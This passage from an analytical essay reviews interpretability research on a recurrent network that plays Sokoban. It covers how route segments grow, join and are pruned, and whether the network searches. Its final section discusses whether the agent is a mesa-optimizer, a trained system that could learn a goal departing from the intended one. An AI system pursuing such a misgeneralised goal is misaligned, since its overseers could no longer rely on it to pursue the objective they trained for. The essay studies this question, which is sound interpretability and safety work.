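forward        0    0.5   0.5    0     0     0    0.5   0.5
backward      0.5   0.5    0     0     0    0.5   0.5    0
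stopping     -0.5    0     0     0     0     0     0   -0.5
new value      0     1    0.5    0     0    0.5    1     0
```

The forward kernel has extended the box's segment to square 3, and the backward kernel has extended the target's segment to square 6. Each kernel also acts on the other segment. The forward kernel tries to continue the target's segment onto the target itself, and the backward kernel tries to extend the box's segment back behind the box. The stopping signals cancel both. The second update starts from the new values:

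```
square         1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8
               A     B     .     .     .     .     .     T
forward        0    0.5   0.75  0.25   0    0.25  0.75  0.5
backward      0.5   0.75  0.25   0    0.25  0.75  0.5    0
stopping     -0.5    0     0     0     0     0     0   -0.5
new value      0     1     1    0.25  0.25   1     1     0
```

All six squares from which the box needs a push are now active. Square 4 got its activation from the box's side and square 5 from the target's side. The same formula produced both values, and it contains no test for whether two segments have met.

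In the real network, the kernels act on the grids *i*, *j*, *f* and *o*, which together determine the new activation. The network also has several channels for each direction, in different layers, so a signal that passes between "right" channels in successive layers can advance several squares in a single step. On a 20x20 level, the activations reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

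The real kernels are also much less tidy than the example. Taufeeque and colleagues show the clean forward and backward patterns as averages over many kernels. When they plotted the individual kernels between "down" channels for boxes, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The mechanism therefore describes what the kernels do together, and individual kernels may do other things too. The best support for it is that making the recurrent kernels 20% stronger let routes extend further on large boards.

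### Turning a corner

Linear kernels alone could only solve levels where each box is in line with a target. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. Suppose there is a RIGHT arrow on some square. A later push up would have to start from the square to its right, because that is where the box will be. An earlier push up would have to start from the square below, because that push brings the box onto the arrow:

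```
turn after the arrow      turn before the arrow

. .                       > .
> ^                       ^ .
```

A single kernel from the RIGHT channel to the UP channel can activate both of these squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network uses the same turn kernels to continue forward segments, which start at a box, and backward segments, which start at a target.

The turn kernels have smaller weights than the linear ones, so when a segment could either go straight on or turn, the straight continuation gets more activation and usually suppresses the turn. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the order in their talk slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, as straight lines first, then turns near walls or near squares that already have an arrow at right angles. The weights thus bias the network toward long straight pushes, which is sensible in Sokoban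 because the agent has to walk round the box every time the box changes direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider the extension kernels part of a learned transition model. The kernels encode a basic fact about the game, that pushing a box right moves it one square right. But as described, they act on individual squares rather than whole board positions, so a linear kernel that extends a box's route does not itself check whether the agent can reach the square behind the box.

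### Stopping at walls, boxes and targets

The extension kernels would keep growing every segment across the board if nothing opposed them. Negative contributions to the path channels stop this growth, as in the one-row example. Some of these contributions come directly from the encoder, which responds to the picture of the board, and others come from entity channels, especially those that mark targets.

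Taufeeque and colleagues show this in a "right" channel of the middle layer, on a route that has already settled. They calculated what the linear kernels alone would add and found that the activation spilled over at both ends of the route. The encoder and the target channels counteracted this spillover with negative contributions in the same places.

Walls have a similar effect because the network puts negative values in the path channels at obstacles. These values stop a segment from continuing through a wall, although a turn kernel may still lead it to one side. The extension kernels can also carry the negative values back along the segment and erase it.

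The same kind of signal updates the plan during play. After each move, the new picture shows the agent, and perhaps a box, on a different square. The encoder kernels that respond to these changes counteract and delete the activation for the move just made. The route gets shorter from its starting end as the agent carries it out, and the stopping signals prevent the backward kernel from restoring the deleted part.

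### From the route to the next move

The box channels specify how the boxes should move, but only the agent can act. The network therefore copies each box route into the agent channels with a shift of one square. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it and move down. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that copy a "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel one square higher. These kernels also have weights of opposite sign at the two lower corners, which help select one route when several run side by side.

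This gives the agent a path for the pushes but not for the walk to the box. The agent channels fill in the walk with their own forward and backward linear extension kernels. Their stopping signals are on the agent's square and the boxes' squares. So the walk grows in much the same way as a box route, and it depends on the box route for one of its ends. This agrees well with Bush and colleagues' suggestion that the network plans the box routes first and then adds the agent's path, though they based it on a different network.

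The result is a map of moves for the whole board, and the network has to reduce it to one move within the three ticks of a step. It does this with the eight next-action channels, two for each direction, all in the top layer.

Four of these channels pick out the move at the agent's own square. At the first tick of a step, another signal marks where the agent is. The network also subtracts box channels from agent channels, which helps to isolate the next move. For example, if the agent is in row 1 and has to push a box down from rows 2, 3 and 4, the "agent down" channel is active in rows 1 to 3 and the "box down" channel in rows 2 to 4. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a positive value only at the agent's square. Agent channels for the other directions contribute negatively, and by the second tick the agent's square is strongly active in the channel for the next move.

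The other four channels spread this result over the board. The pool-and-inject shortcut takes the maximum of each of the first four channels and copies it to every position. This discards the location, but only the direction matters by this stage. At the last tick, one of the other four channels is active across the whole grid, and the final stage of the network turns it into a move.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this pathway by editing the next-action channels to make the agent take a random move at any point in a level, which worked with high accuracy. This shows that the final stage bases its decision on these channels. It is only weak evidence about how the plan forms, since editing the last step would have the same effect whatever came before it.

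### Other networks and unexplained behaviour

Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered only one DRC(3,3) network, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove their results hold for others. The channels and kernels they found could be an accident of that network's random starting weights.

They are nevertheless fairly confident that the same mechanism would appear in any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban without a built-in model, including that of Bush and colleagues, partly because independently trained networks perform about equally well and all benefit from extra thinking time. This is suggestive at best, because networks with different mechanisms can behave alike. Looking for path channels in the Bush agent would be a better test. They make no such claim for other architectures or games, where they think a network might learn a different algorithm.

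They also describe their analysis as partial and list two habits of the agent that it does not explain. One is that the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another, then returns to the first to save steps. The path channels contain routes for both boxes, but it is not clear what makes the agent switch or when.

The network also sometimes chooses a different route after a small change to the level, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle, even when the change doesn't affect which route is best. A network that compared two routes in full should do this only when they were nearly equally good. In a network where activation spreads from square to square and the stronger direction suppresses the weaker, a small difference near the start of a route could easily decide the outcome.

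## Weights: how segments join and failed routes are removed

The plan extension kernels give the FAR.AI network more route segments than it can use. Several may lead away from one box, and several may arrive at one target. The network has to keep the segments that fit together and drop the rest. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their study of path channels, traces how the network does this on a few levels built for the purpose.

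### Two equally good routes

In one of these levels, the target is diagonally below the box, and two routes to it are equally good: down then right, or right then down. Taufeeque and colleagues added the activations of a "box down" and a "box right" channel and plotted the sum over successive ticks. The sketch shows the pattern on an invented board, with the box in the top left corner. The plus sign means both directions are active on the box's square.

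```
early           later           settled

+ > . .         + > > v         v . . .
v . . .         v . . v         v . . .
. . . v         v . . v         v . . .
. . > T         > > > T         > > > T
```

Both routes are visible at the second tick, because the encoder has started segments at the box and at the target. On the box's square, DOWN and RIGHT have similar activations. From the second tick to the eighth, the linear and turn kernels extend the segments from both ends. At the sixth tick, the last of the second step, DOWN becomes dominant on the box's square and RIGHT fades.

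This choice gives the route that starts with a push down a strong first square, and the forward kernels keep strengthening that route from there. The other route no longer gets any support from the box. The forward kernels can also carry a negative value from its first square towards its far end, which would erase the rest of that route.

The kernels were still extending segments two ticks after the network chose a direction, so it may not need a finished route before choosing. Elsewhere in the same study, however, Taufeeque and colleagues describe one direction taking over as soon as a valid route exists. Whether the route or the choice comes first could differ between levels. A plot of each square's activation at every tick would show whether the winning route was complete at the sixth tick.

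### How one direction wins

The choice between directions at a square comes from the weights that connect the short-term path channels there to each other. On average, these weights make each direction strengthen itself and weaken the other three. The result passes through a sigmoid, which pushes low values towards 0 and high values towards 1. After a few updates, only the strongest direction is left.

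A small example with invented weights shows the process for two directions. Let *d* and *r* be the activations of DOWN and RIGHT on the box's square, and let each update be

d ← 1.5 d − 0.5 r

r ← 1.4 r − 0.5 d

with results above 1 cut to 1 and results below 0 cut to 0. If both start at 0.5, they develop like this:

| Update | DOWN | RIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
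| 2 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The two lines differ only in that DOWN strengthens itself slightly more than RIGHT does. The real network has the same bias. Its weight from "down" to itself is larger than its weight from "right" to itself, and Taufeeque and colleagues say this breaks the tie. The bias matters only when the directions are nearly equal. In the example, RIGHT would win if it started at 0.6 and DOWN at 0.5.

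An easy further test of a fixed bias like this is to mirror the level along its diagonal. The agent would then start on the other side of the box, but the box should still go down first. If the box went right first, the agent's position would explain the choice better than the weights. The test seems worth running because small changes in the agent's position sometimes alter which route the network picks.

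To test whether the inhibition causes the choice, Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. In their slides, they make the stronger claim that the network cannot select a plan without these kernels.

The test covers a single level, built so that the two routes would tie, and the paper reports no figures for ordinary play. Without winner-takes-all inhibition, the network still produced two routes between the box and the target. So at least in this level, the network can link a forward and a backward segment without the inhibition, but needs it to eliminate one of the routes.

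### Whether anything detects the meeting

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network joins segments into one plan through a winner-takes-all mechanism, which makes a growing route connect to whichever segment has the highest activation. They do not report any channel or kernel that detects when two segments have met.

A corner shows how this could work without a separate check. Suppose that a forward segment is coming from the left and a backward segment is coming up from the target, and both are about to reach the square marked *x*:

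```
before          after

> > x .         > > v .
. . v .         . . v .
. . T .         . . T .
```

The forward segment contributes to RIGHT on *x* through a linear kernel and, more weakly, to DOWN through a turn kernel. The backward segment also contributes to DOWN, through its own linear kernel. If linear kernels contribute 0.5 and turn kernels 0.2 (again invented numbers), DOWN gets 0.7 and RIGHT 0.5. DOWN then suppresses RIGHT, joining the two segments into one route.

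Without the backward segment, RIGHT would have won by 0.5 to 0.2 and the forward segment would have gone straight on. The backward segment therefore changes the outcome on *x*, but only by adding to a sum that the network computes on every square. If this is how joining works, the network processes a square where segments meet in the same way as any other. Taufeeque and colleagues have not published this breakdown of contributions for a meeting square, so the example is inferred from their kernels.

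A detector could still exist among the channels the researchers understand least. They examined all 96 hidden-state channels and informally described nearly every one. A few descriptions come close to "this route reaches a target". One long-term channel responds to rightward pushes that end on a target, and its activation is higher nearer the target. Another responds to some horizontal pushes that end on a target. But a segment that has grown backward from a target also ends on one, whether or not it has reached a box, so these channels may only be marking backward segments. One could test this by checking whether their activations jump at the tick when a forward segment arrives.

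It is harder to rule out a hidden detector among the 21 unlabeled channels. Taufeeque and colleagues call these channels heuristics and think they matter more on difficult levels. They are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term path channels predict the next move almost perfectly. If so, a hidden detector would also have to act by strengthening or weakening arrows.

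It is unclear why segments tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading evenly in every direction. They do this only if the box and the target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The extension kernels apply the same weights everywhere, so they do not obviously produce this bias. Taufeeque and colleagues describe one channel in the bottom layer as having a positive field around the target, which might cause the bias, but they do not test this. Without this bias, two segments on a large board could easily miss each other.

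### Removing a route that runs into a wall

Winner-takes-all can commit the network to a direction that later turns out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues studied this on a 20x20 level they call the "backtrack level". They mark three squares on it. At D1 a backward segment has a choice, at D2 it meets a wall and turns, and at D3 it hits another wall and cannot go on. The sketch is heavily simplified and leaves out most walls. In it, D1 is the right-hand square of the third row, D2 is the corner above it, and D3 is the wall at the left end of the second row. The box is at the left end of the third row.

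```
blocked         pruned          new branch

. . . . #       . . . . #       . . . . #
# > > > v       # . . . .       # . . . .
> > . . v       > > . . v       > > > > v
. . . . v       . . . . v       . . . . v
. . . . T       . . . . T       . . . . T
```

The segment grows upward from the target, although its arrows point down. At D1 it could continue upward with more DOWN arrows or branch left with RIGHT arrows. The linear kernels are much stronger than the turn kernels, so the DOWN arrows continue up to D2. There the segment has to turn, and it grows left until it reaches the wall at D3.

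The "box right" channel has strongly negative values on wall squares such as D3. These values come mainly from the grid *o*, and the forward kernel for pushes to the right spreads them back along the segment. It copies a negative number to the next square just as it copies a positive one.

A row of four squares with a wall on its left is enough to show the effect. Take only the forward half of the invented kernel used earlier, r(q) ← 0.5 r(q−1) + 0.5 r(q), and hold the wall at −1:

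| Update | Wall | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.88 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The route disappears from the wall outward. In the real network, the negative values eventually weaken DOWN at D1. RIGHT, which had been weaker there, can then replace it, and the segment grows to the left along a path that does lead to the box. The collision is visible at tick 17 and the corrected route at tick 29, so the repair takes at most about four steps.

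Taufeeque and colleagues call this "a form of backtracking". In a textbook search, backtracking means returning to a stored choice and trying the next option on a list. Their description includes no such list. The turn kernel proposes RIGHT at D1 at every tick, and this succeeds once the competition has weakened. The network has no obvious record of the branches it has tried, so it might retry a blocked branch if the negative values faded.

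*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short FAR.AI post about earlier work from February 2023, describes something similar in a simpler network that learned to mark the path between two points in a maze. The network gave dead ends negative values and the two endpoints positive ones, and both spread from square to square. They spread past a junction only when a single branch was still undecided. This account is inferred from one picture of 40 updates on a single maze. The mazes also had exactly one path between any two points, so the network never had to choose between routes as the Sokoban agent does.

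### Testing the pruning mechanism

To check that the negative values cause the pruning, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. The blocked segment then remained, and the network tried to connect the two ends through the wall.

They repeated the test on moments from 512 levels, choosing cases in which a square's activation in a path channel fell by more than half in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had been negative in that channel. They then made the neighbour positive and counted a success if the first square's activation no longer fell. This worked in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels (95% confidence interval ±5.0 percentage points) and 48.9% for short-term channels (±3.3).

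They attribute the gap to the fact that negative values also serve other purposes in the short-term channels. Some of these values come from winner-takes-all and others from the way the network avoids deadlocks, whereas the long-term channels hold moves for much later and are not involved in winner-takes-all. The researchers expect that removing those cases from the sample would raise the short-term figure, but they did not try it. The expectation is plausible, since an activation that falls because another direction has won will probably keep falling whatever happens in the neighbouring square.

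The 85.1% success rate may also overstate the evidence for pruning. Changing a neighbour from negative to positive removes a negative signal but also adds a positive one, which the extension kernels would copy onto the square. The square might then hold its value even if the drop had a different cause. Setting the neighbour to zero would remove the negative signal without adding a positive one. If the success rate stayed near 85%, the evidence for pruning would be much stronger.

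The backtrack level avoids part of this problem because the intervention there changed the whole route as the mechanism predicts. Together, the two tests make it likely that negative values at obstacles remove many failed routes. They provide less evidence about routes that fail for reasons other than a wall, such as the one in the hand-built level from the Bush agent's tests, where the box would have blocked the agent's own way.

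### Choosing the longer route

The network usually finds the shortest route for a box. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether it does this by comparing lengths, using a level in which a box can reach its target by a route of 13 squares on the left or one of 7 squares on the right. They wrote both routes into the hidden state at the start, almost complete, instead of letting the network grow them, and varied how much was missing.

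| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Route that won |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

When each route was missing two squares, both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation, which Taufeeque and colleagues attribute to the linear kernels. Winner-takes-all then removed the shorter route. Each extra push reduces the agent's reward by at least 0.1, so taking the longer route would reduce it by at least 0.6 over the level. When the longer route had one more square to fill, it reached the target later, and the network kept the shorter route.

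The network seems to select whichever route connects first, which in normal play is usually the shorter one. Suppose a 7-square route and a 13-square route each begin with one arrow at the box and one before the target, then grow by one square per round from each end. The shorter route has five squares left to fill and is complete after three rounds, while the longer one has eleven and needs six. The shorter route therefore has three rounds to suppress the longer route before that route can connect, and no part of the network has to count squares or compare lengths.

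Turn kernels are weaker than linear ones, so a route with many corners should grow more slowly than a straight one. This difference could be used to test, in ordinary levels, whether the network chooses routes by arrival time or by true length. If it goes by arrival time, it should sometimes prefer a slightly longer route with few corners to a shorter one that zigzags. That preference could be hard to interpret, because corners also make the agent walk further, so the longer route may take fewer moves in total. To rule this out, one could build levels in which the zigzag still takes fewer total moves.

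In the earlier version of their study, Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations along a route to a value function, because positive and negative values spread along the route and the strongest route survives. They concede that these values "do not capture plan length at all", even though the training reward includes a penalty for every step. The abstract of the later version no longer mentions a value function. One level with two starting states is limited evidence for "at all", and the researchers planted activations that the network might never produce on its own. Still, a procedure that scored finished routes by their total step penalty should have picked the 7-square route both times.

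The network's final stage has to estimate the reward still to come, which depends on how many moves are left. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the network can estimate the length of its plan without using that estimate to choose between routes.

### Fading routes on large boards

The extension kernels only had to work on 10x10 boards during training. On larger boards, routes fade before they are complete. In a 40x40 variant of the backtrack level, the activations faded 10 to 15 squares from where they began, and the agent failed.

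Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the kernels by which the hidden states feed into the next update, multiplying all their weights by 1.2. Routes then stayed active over longer distances:

| Level | Largest size solved, original weights | Largest size solved, weights × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 15x15 | 25x25 |
| Backtrack | 20x20 (30x30 fails) | 40x40 |

The zigzag result also helps explain why Taufeeque and colleagues had seen the network fail on levels of 16x16 and larger. The probes that chose its moves could have caused those failures, but the later experiments used the same kind of probe, and strengthening the kernels alone was enough to solve larger levels. Fading routes were therefore a major cause of the failures.

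A rough calculation shows why a modest change has such a large effect. If each extension passes on a fraction *g* of the activation, *g*ⁿ is left after *n* squares. The values of *g* here are again invented.

| | Fraction passed on | Left after 15 squares | Left after one circuit of a four-square loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Weights × 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
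| Weights × 1.4 | 1.12 | grows to the maximum | grows to the maximum |

At 0.96 a route still fades eventually, which fits the finding that the strengthened network fails in the same way on much larger levels. Above 1, an activation can sustain itself without input from a box or a target.

This may be what happened when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights by 1.4. On the 40x40 backtrack level, part of the plan settled into a closed loop of arrows, and the network could not leave it to explore other paths. Activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly from step to step, with no apparent pattern.

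The loop also fits how Taufeeque and colleagues changed the weights. They strengthened the connections between hidden states but not the encoder, which directly supplies many of the signals that stop a route at walls and boxes. Extension therefore became 40% stronger while those stopping signals stayed the same. They found that scaling all the network's weights, which would have kept the two in proportion, worked less well, as did scaling only the kernels of the path channels.

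In the unmodified network, fading may keep loops from persisting. A loop that receives no activation from a box or a target would weaken on every circuit and disappear. One could test this by planting a closed loop in the hidden state on an ordinary 10x10 board, in the same way as the 13-square and 7-square routes, and counting the ticks until it vanished.

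## Whether the joining step is goal-directed search

After their first experiments on the FAR.AI agent, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the evidence "highly suggests" an online search algorithm, meaning one that searches afresh as the agent plays. They could not rule out multi-step heuristics, or rules of thumb that cover several moves at once. Later analysis of the weights has made rules of thumb alone less plausible, because routes in this network grow, run into walls and are replaced by other routes. But the kernels that produce this behaviour mostly connect neighbouring squares, and such kernels could either carry out a search or satisfy local constraints.

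### The case for search

The case for search rests on six premises, and both groups have contributed evidence.

| Premise | Evidence from the Bush agent | Evidence from the FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents candidate plans | Decoded routes that later change | Two routes for one box, active at the same time |
| It extends them with something like a transition model | Decoded routes that grow from boxes and targets | Plan extension kernels |
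| It evaluates them | Abandoned routes and reassigned targets | Path activations that resemble a value function |
| It prunes those that fail | Abandoned routes | Negative values that spread from obstacles |
| It selects one | Plans that tend to link each box to one target | Winner-takes-all between directions |
| The selected plan controls the agent | Interventions that steer whole episodes | Edits that change the next move |

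The last premise has the best support, but it and most of the others would also be true of a network that only satisfied local constraints. The exception is the premise about evaluation, at least if evaluation means judging a whole plan by its outcome.

Some of the evidence for candidate plans comes from mistakes in the decoded plans. Bush and colleagues noticed that wrong arrows almost always disappear later, and that some appear briefly in one layer of an otherwise correct plan. They suspect that the agent is considering variations. But a network that was resolving constraints would also pass through wrong arrangements before reaching a consistent one, so the mistakes fit both explanations.

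It is also unclear what counts as a candidate plan, because no known feature of an arrow marks which route it belongs to. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. The "many plans" part of that definition is easy to meet on a grid. Suppose a box has to cross an empty 8x8 board from one corner to the opposite one, ignoring where the agent would have to stand. There are 3,432 shortest routes, and 112 arrows cover all of them. A network with all 112 arrows active would in a sense represent 3,432 plans without having examined any of them.

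The transition model has a similar problem. The extension kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues found contain real knowledge of the game, which would be hard to explain as a by-product. But the same fact can be worded as "a push right from here takes the box to the next square", which makes the kernel part of a search, or as "an arrow pointing right needs a continuation on the next square", which makes it a constraint.

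Bush and colleagues also think the efficiency of bidirectional search may explain why the performance of DRCs rivalled that of architectures that rely on forward search. Growing plans from both ends probably helps, but it saves about the same number of ticks whether or not the network is searching.

That leaves evaluation, for which Bush and colleagues use two standards. In their main text, an agent only has to avoid or improve bad plans, but in their appendix it has to arrive at its plan "by means of evaluating different possible plans". The network meets the looser standard, as the abandoned routes show. To meet the stricter one, it would have to compare alternatives by their consequences, but the only comparison anyone has traced in the weights is between directions on a single square.

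The FAR.AI group did not set out to match the network to a textbook search. In their acknowledgements, they thank Chris Cundy, a co-author of the 2024 study, for insisting on a short takeaway. They write that they would not otherwise have realised that the mechanisms correspond to components of classical planning. So they probably didn't find these components just because they were looking for them. But they chose the names after finding the mechanisms, and other names might fit as well.

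### The case for local constraints

Both groups found that the network stores a route as a direction at each square. Nobody has found it expanding whole board positions one after another. The Bush agent forms box routes even on boards without an agent, which are not legal positions. Judging from the weights, segments seem to join through the same neighbour-to-neighbour sums that extend them, and a closed loop of directions can persist even though it leads nowhere.

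Square-by-square storage is weak evidence because a breadth-first search on a grid can store its results in the same way. The missing whole-board positions are stronger evidence, but the FAR.AI network has 29 channels that mix several directions and 21 without a label, and information about the whole position could be spread over them. The loop would be excellent evidence if it had occurred in the original network, but it appeared only with strengthened weights.

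Two other findings count against constraint propagation in its textbook form. Textbook propagation only removes values and never restores them, but on the backtrack level, DOWN suppressed RIGHT at square D1 and RIGHT came back once DOWN had weakened. Textbook propagation also ends with the same set of remaining values whatever order it works in, but when the FAR.AI group planted a long and a short route in the hidden state, one extra missing square was enough to change which route won.

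On the local reading, "settling" therefore describes the process better than "propagation". Many networks with mutual inhibition have several stable states, and which one they reach depends on the starting values and the timing. In such a network, a suppressed direction can become active again, and the network can get stuck in a loop.

### Abandoned routes and reassigned targets

Supporters of the search interpretation can reply that local settling doesn't explain the network's most impressive corrections. Negative values can erase a route that runs into a wall, but in the hand-built corridor level no wall blocks the box's route, and the problem is with the agent's walk.

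In the FAR.AI network, the known kernels carry information from the box routes to the agent's path. To reject the corridor route, the network would need a kernel that carries information the other way, from a walk the agent cannot make back to the box's arrows. The FAR.AI group does not describe such a kernel. The Bush agent probably has something like it, since adding one arrow for the agent's path changed which way the agent pushed a box.

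A simpler explanation may be that the network learned from many training levels that a box pushed round a corner into a narrow corridor tends to get stuck, and so suppresses the turn wherever it finds that pattern of walls. One could test this by opening another passage, several squares away, that lets the agent reach the square behind the box, so that the corridor route works. If the network still abandoned the route, the pattern of walls would be the likely cause. If it kept the route, information about the agent's walk must be reaching the box's plan.

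Reassigned targets are even harder to explain with the known mechanisms. The winner-takes-all inhibition that the FAR.AI group found acts between directions on the same square. If two routes enter a target from different sides, their last arrows are on different squares, so they don't inhibit each other. If the routes merge before the target, they share their last arrows, so no directions compete there. In either case, the inhibition would leave both boxes heading for the same target.

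A small addition would be enough, though. Suppose that arrows entering the same target also inhibited each other. Box A can reach only target 1, while box B can reach target 1 or target 2. Give every first arrow an activation of 0.6, and let a rival direction on the same square subtract half of its own activation:

| First arrow | Rival on the same square | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A towards target 1 | none | 0.6 |
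| B towards target 1 | B towards target 2 | 0.3 |
| B towards target 2 | B towards target 1 | 0.3 |

If the routes carry these strengths to target 1, A's route is stronger there, at 0.6 to B's 0.3. B's route to target 1 then fades, and its route to target 2 replaces it. Box A, which has only one option, keeps its target without the network ever counting each box's options. Bush and colleagues decoded a reassignment with the same outcome.

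The numbers and the extra inhibition are invented, so this shows only that a local mechanism could assign the boxes correctly. If strength at the target decides, the wrong box should sometimes win, for example when the box with a single option is far away and its route arrives late and weak. A network that worked out the consequences of each assignment would not make that mistake, given enough ticks.

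### A separate route search for each box

A third reading fits the evidence better than the other two. Repeated local updates can carry out a breadth-first search, as the distance rule for a single box showed. The network could be running a parallel route search for every box on the same grids, with routes rather than whole positions as the candidates. "Search" would then fairly describe how one box gets its route, but not how the network fits the routes of four boxes and the agent together.

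The FAR.AI group came close to this view. In the abstract of the June 2025 version of their study, they listed ways the algorithm differs from classical search. The network has no unified representation of the state and considers each box separately, and each layer has its own plan representation and value function, which increases search depth. In the conclusion, they described the result as "familiar mechanisms in alien ways".

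The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is more cautious. Taufeeque and colleagues dropped "learned search" from the title, which is now *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, with "a Mechanistic Description of Planning" in the subtitle. The new abstract describes a "planning-like" algorithm and omits the value function and the list of differences from classical search. The path channels, the extension kernels and the negative values at obstacles are the same in both versions, but the new version claims less about what they amount to, which seems right. Omitting the list is a pity, however, because it included the separate treatment of boxes, the most useful single fact for deciding what kind of search this could be.

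Coordination between the boxes must be important, because the order of pushes matters in many Sokoban levels and the FAR.AI agent solves about three quarters of the medium-difficulty levels without any thinking steps. The long-term and short-term channels explain how two boxes can use one square at different times, but not what determines which box goes first.

The FAR.AI group admits that they can't explain how the agent switches between half-pushed boxes to save steps. A search over whole positions would do this without any special mechanism, because every plan it compared would include the agent's walking.

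The explanation could be local. The agent's path has to start from its current square at every step, so the nearest useful push may connect first. Always taking the nearest push would often save steps without comparing total distances, but it would also lead the agent to make some nearby pushes too early. The agent does make premature pushes when it has no extra thinking time. This doesn't establish that the nearest push is the default, but it would be easy to count how often the agent's next push is the nearest one available.

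The other admitted gap is that the network is sensitive to changes that should make no difference. This is evidence against a search that compares complete plans and picks the best one. It is weaker evidence against search in general, because a program that stops at the first workable plan is also sensitive to the order in which it explores. The FAR.AI network seems to favour the route that connects first, so if it is searching at all, it would be doing this second kind of search.

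### Path activations as a value function

A value function estimates how much reward will follow. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the estimate should satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that the action leads to, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount at or slightly below 1. A path channel has the right format for this, since it holds a number for each square and direction. The FAR.AI group argued in June 2025 that the numbers also do the right job. They compared the negative values at walls to the way a game-playing program passes a bad outcome back to the moves that led there.

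The corridor with six pushes is a simple check. Count 1 for reaching the target and subtract 0.1 for each push, with no discount and no finishing bonus. The values then rise towards the target, while the simplified kernels from the earlier example settle at the same activation everywhere:

| Square | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a push to the right | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
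| Settled activation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the test with planted routes, the longer route arrived with the higher activation and won. This is evidence against even a rough ranking of routes by length, which might be all a network needs. Activation does weaken over long distances, though, which looks a little like a discount.

A deeper difference is the direction in which information travels. The value of a push depends only on what can happen afterwards. In the DRC, the forward kernels also bring activation from the box's side, so a push gains strength from being connected to a box. The FAR.AI group acknowledges that this two-way spread along a path makes the mechanism more complex than its counterpart in a game tree. Because of it, a path activation also looks more like an estimate of whether the final route will use the push than of how much reward the push will bring, which would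 explain why the activations predict future moves so well.

The DRC's output stage computes a value estimate, but no connection carries it back into the recurrent layers, so the estimate cannot help choose between routes while the agent is playing.

Taufeeque and colleagues now write in their slides that they can identify "sort of a value function". This is roughly right, because the activations rank the options wherever routes compete. But the ranking depends on connection strength and arrival time, and there is no known estimate of reward behind it.

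### The claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer

A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They worried that training rewards good behaviour without fixing the goal behind it, so a system could learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it later. The FAR.AI group wanted a real example so that researchers could study this problem. In June 2025 the group wrote that its work settles the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. An earlier candidate was transformers that fit a linear regression to examples in their input, but the group considered these hardly agentic.

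The claim remains, though its wording changed between versions. In the slides, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a "Concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" and define the term as an AI that optimises a goal and is itself the product of an optimiser. Any network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, trivially meets the second condition, so whether the label applies depends on whether the network optimises a goal.

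The agent optimizes in a loose sense, since it finds routes to targets on boards it has never seen and finds new ones when a wall appears. But that sense is broad enough to include FAR.AI's earlier maze network. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* concludes that the maze network is "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but that its range of goals is too limited for it to be of much use in studying more capable ones. If filling dead ends locally is enough to qualify, calling the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer does not tell us whether it searches or satisfies constraints.

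Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser more strictly, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. The DRC arguably searches through routes, but nobody has yet identified such an objective in it. The path activations were the best candidate, and they seem to measure how well a route connects rather than how good its outcome is. The agent is therefore a mesa-optimizer by the definition in the slides, if "optimises" is read loosely, but it has not been shown to meet Hubinger and colleagues' original definition.

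The FAR.AI group identifies one difference between the training reward and what the network selects: the path activations do not reflect the penalty per step. They call this difference benign, which is fair for Sokoban because the first route to connect is usually the shortest. It is a weak example of a learned goal that departs from the intended one, because the network may lack any representation of the step penalty that could count as a different goal.

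### What the goal could be

In the known weights, a target starts backward segments and stops routes from growing past it. Neither effect requires the network to represent that a box *should* end up on the target.

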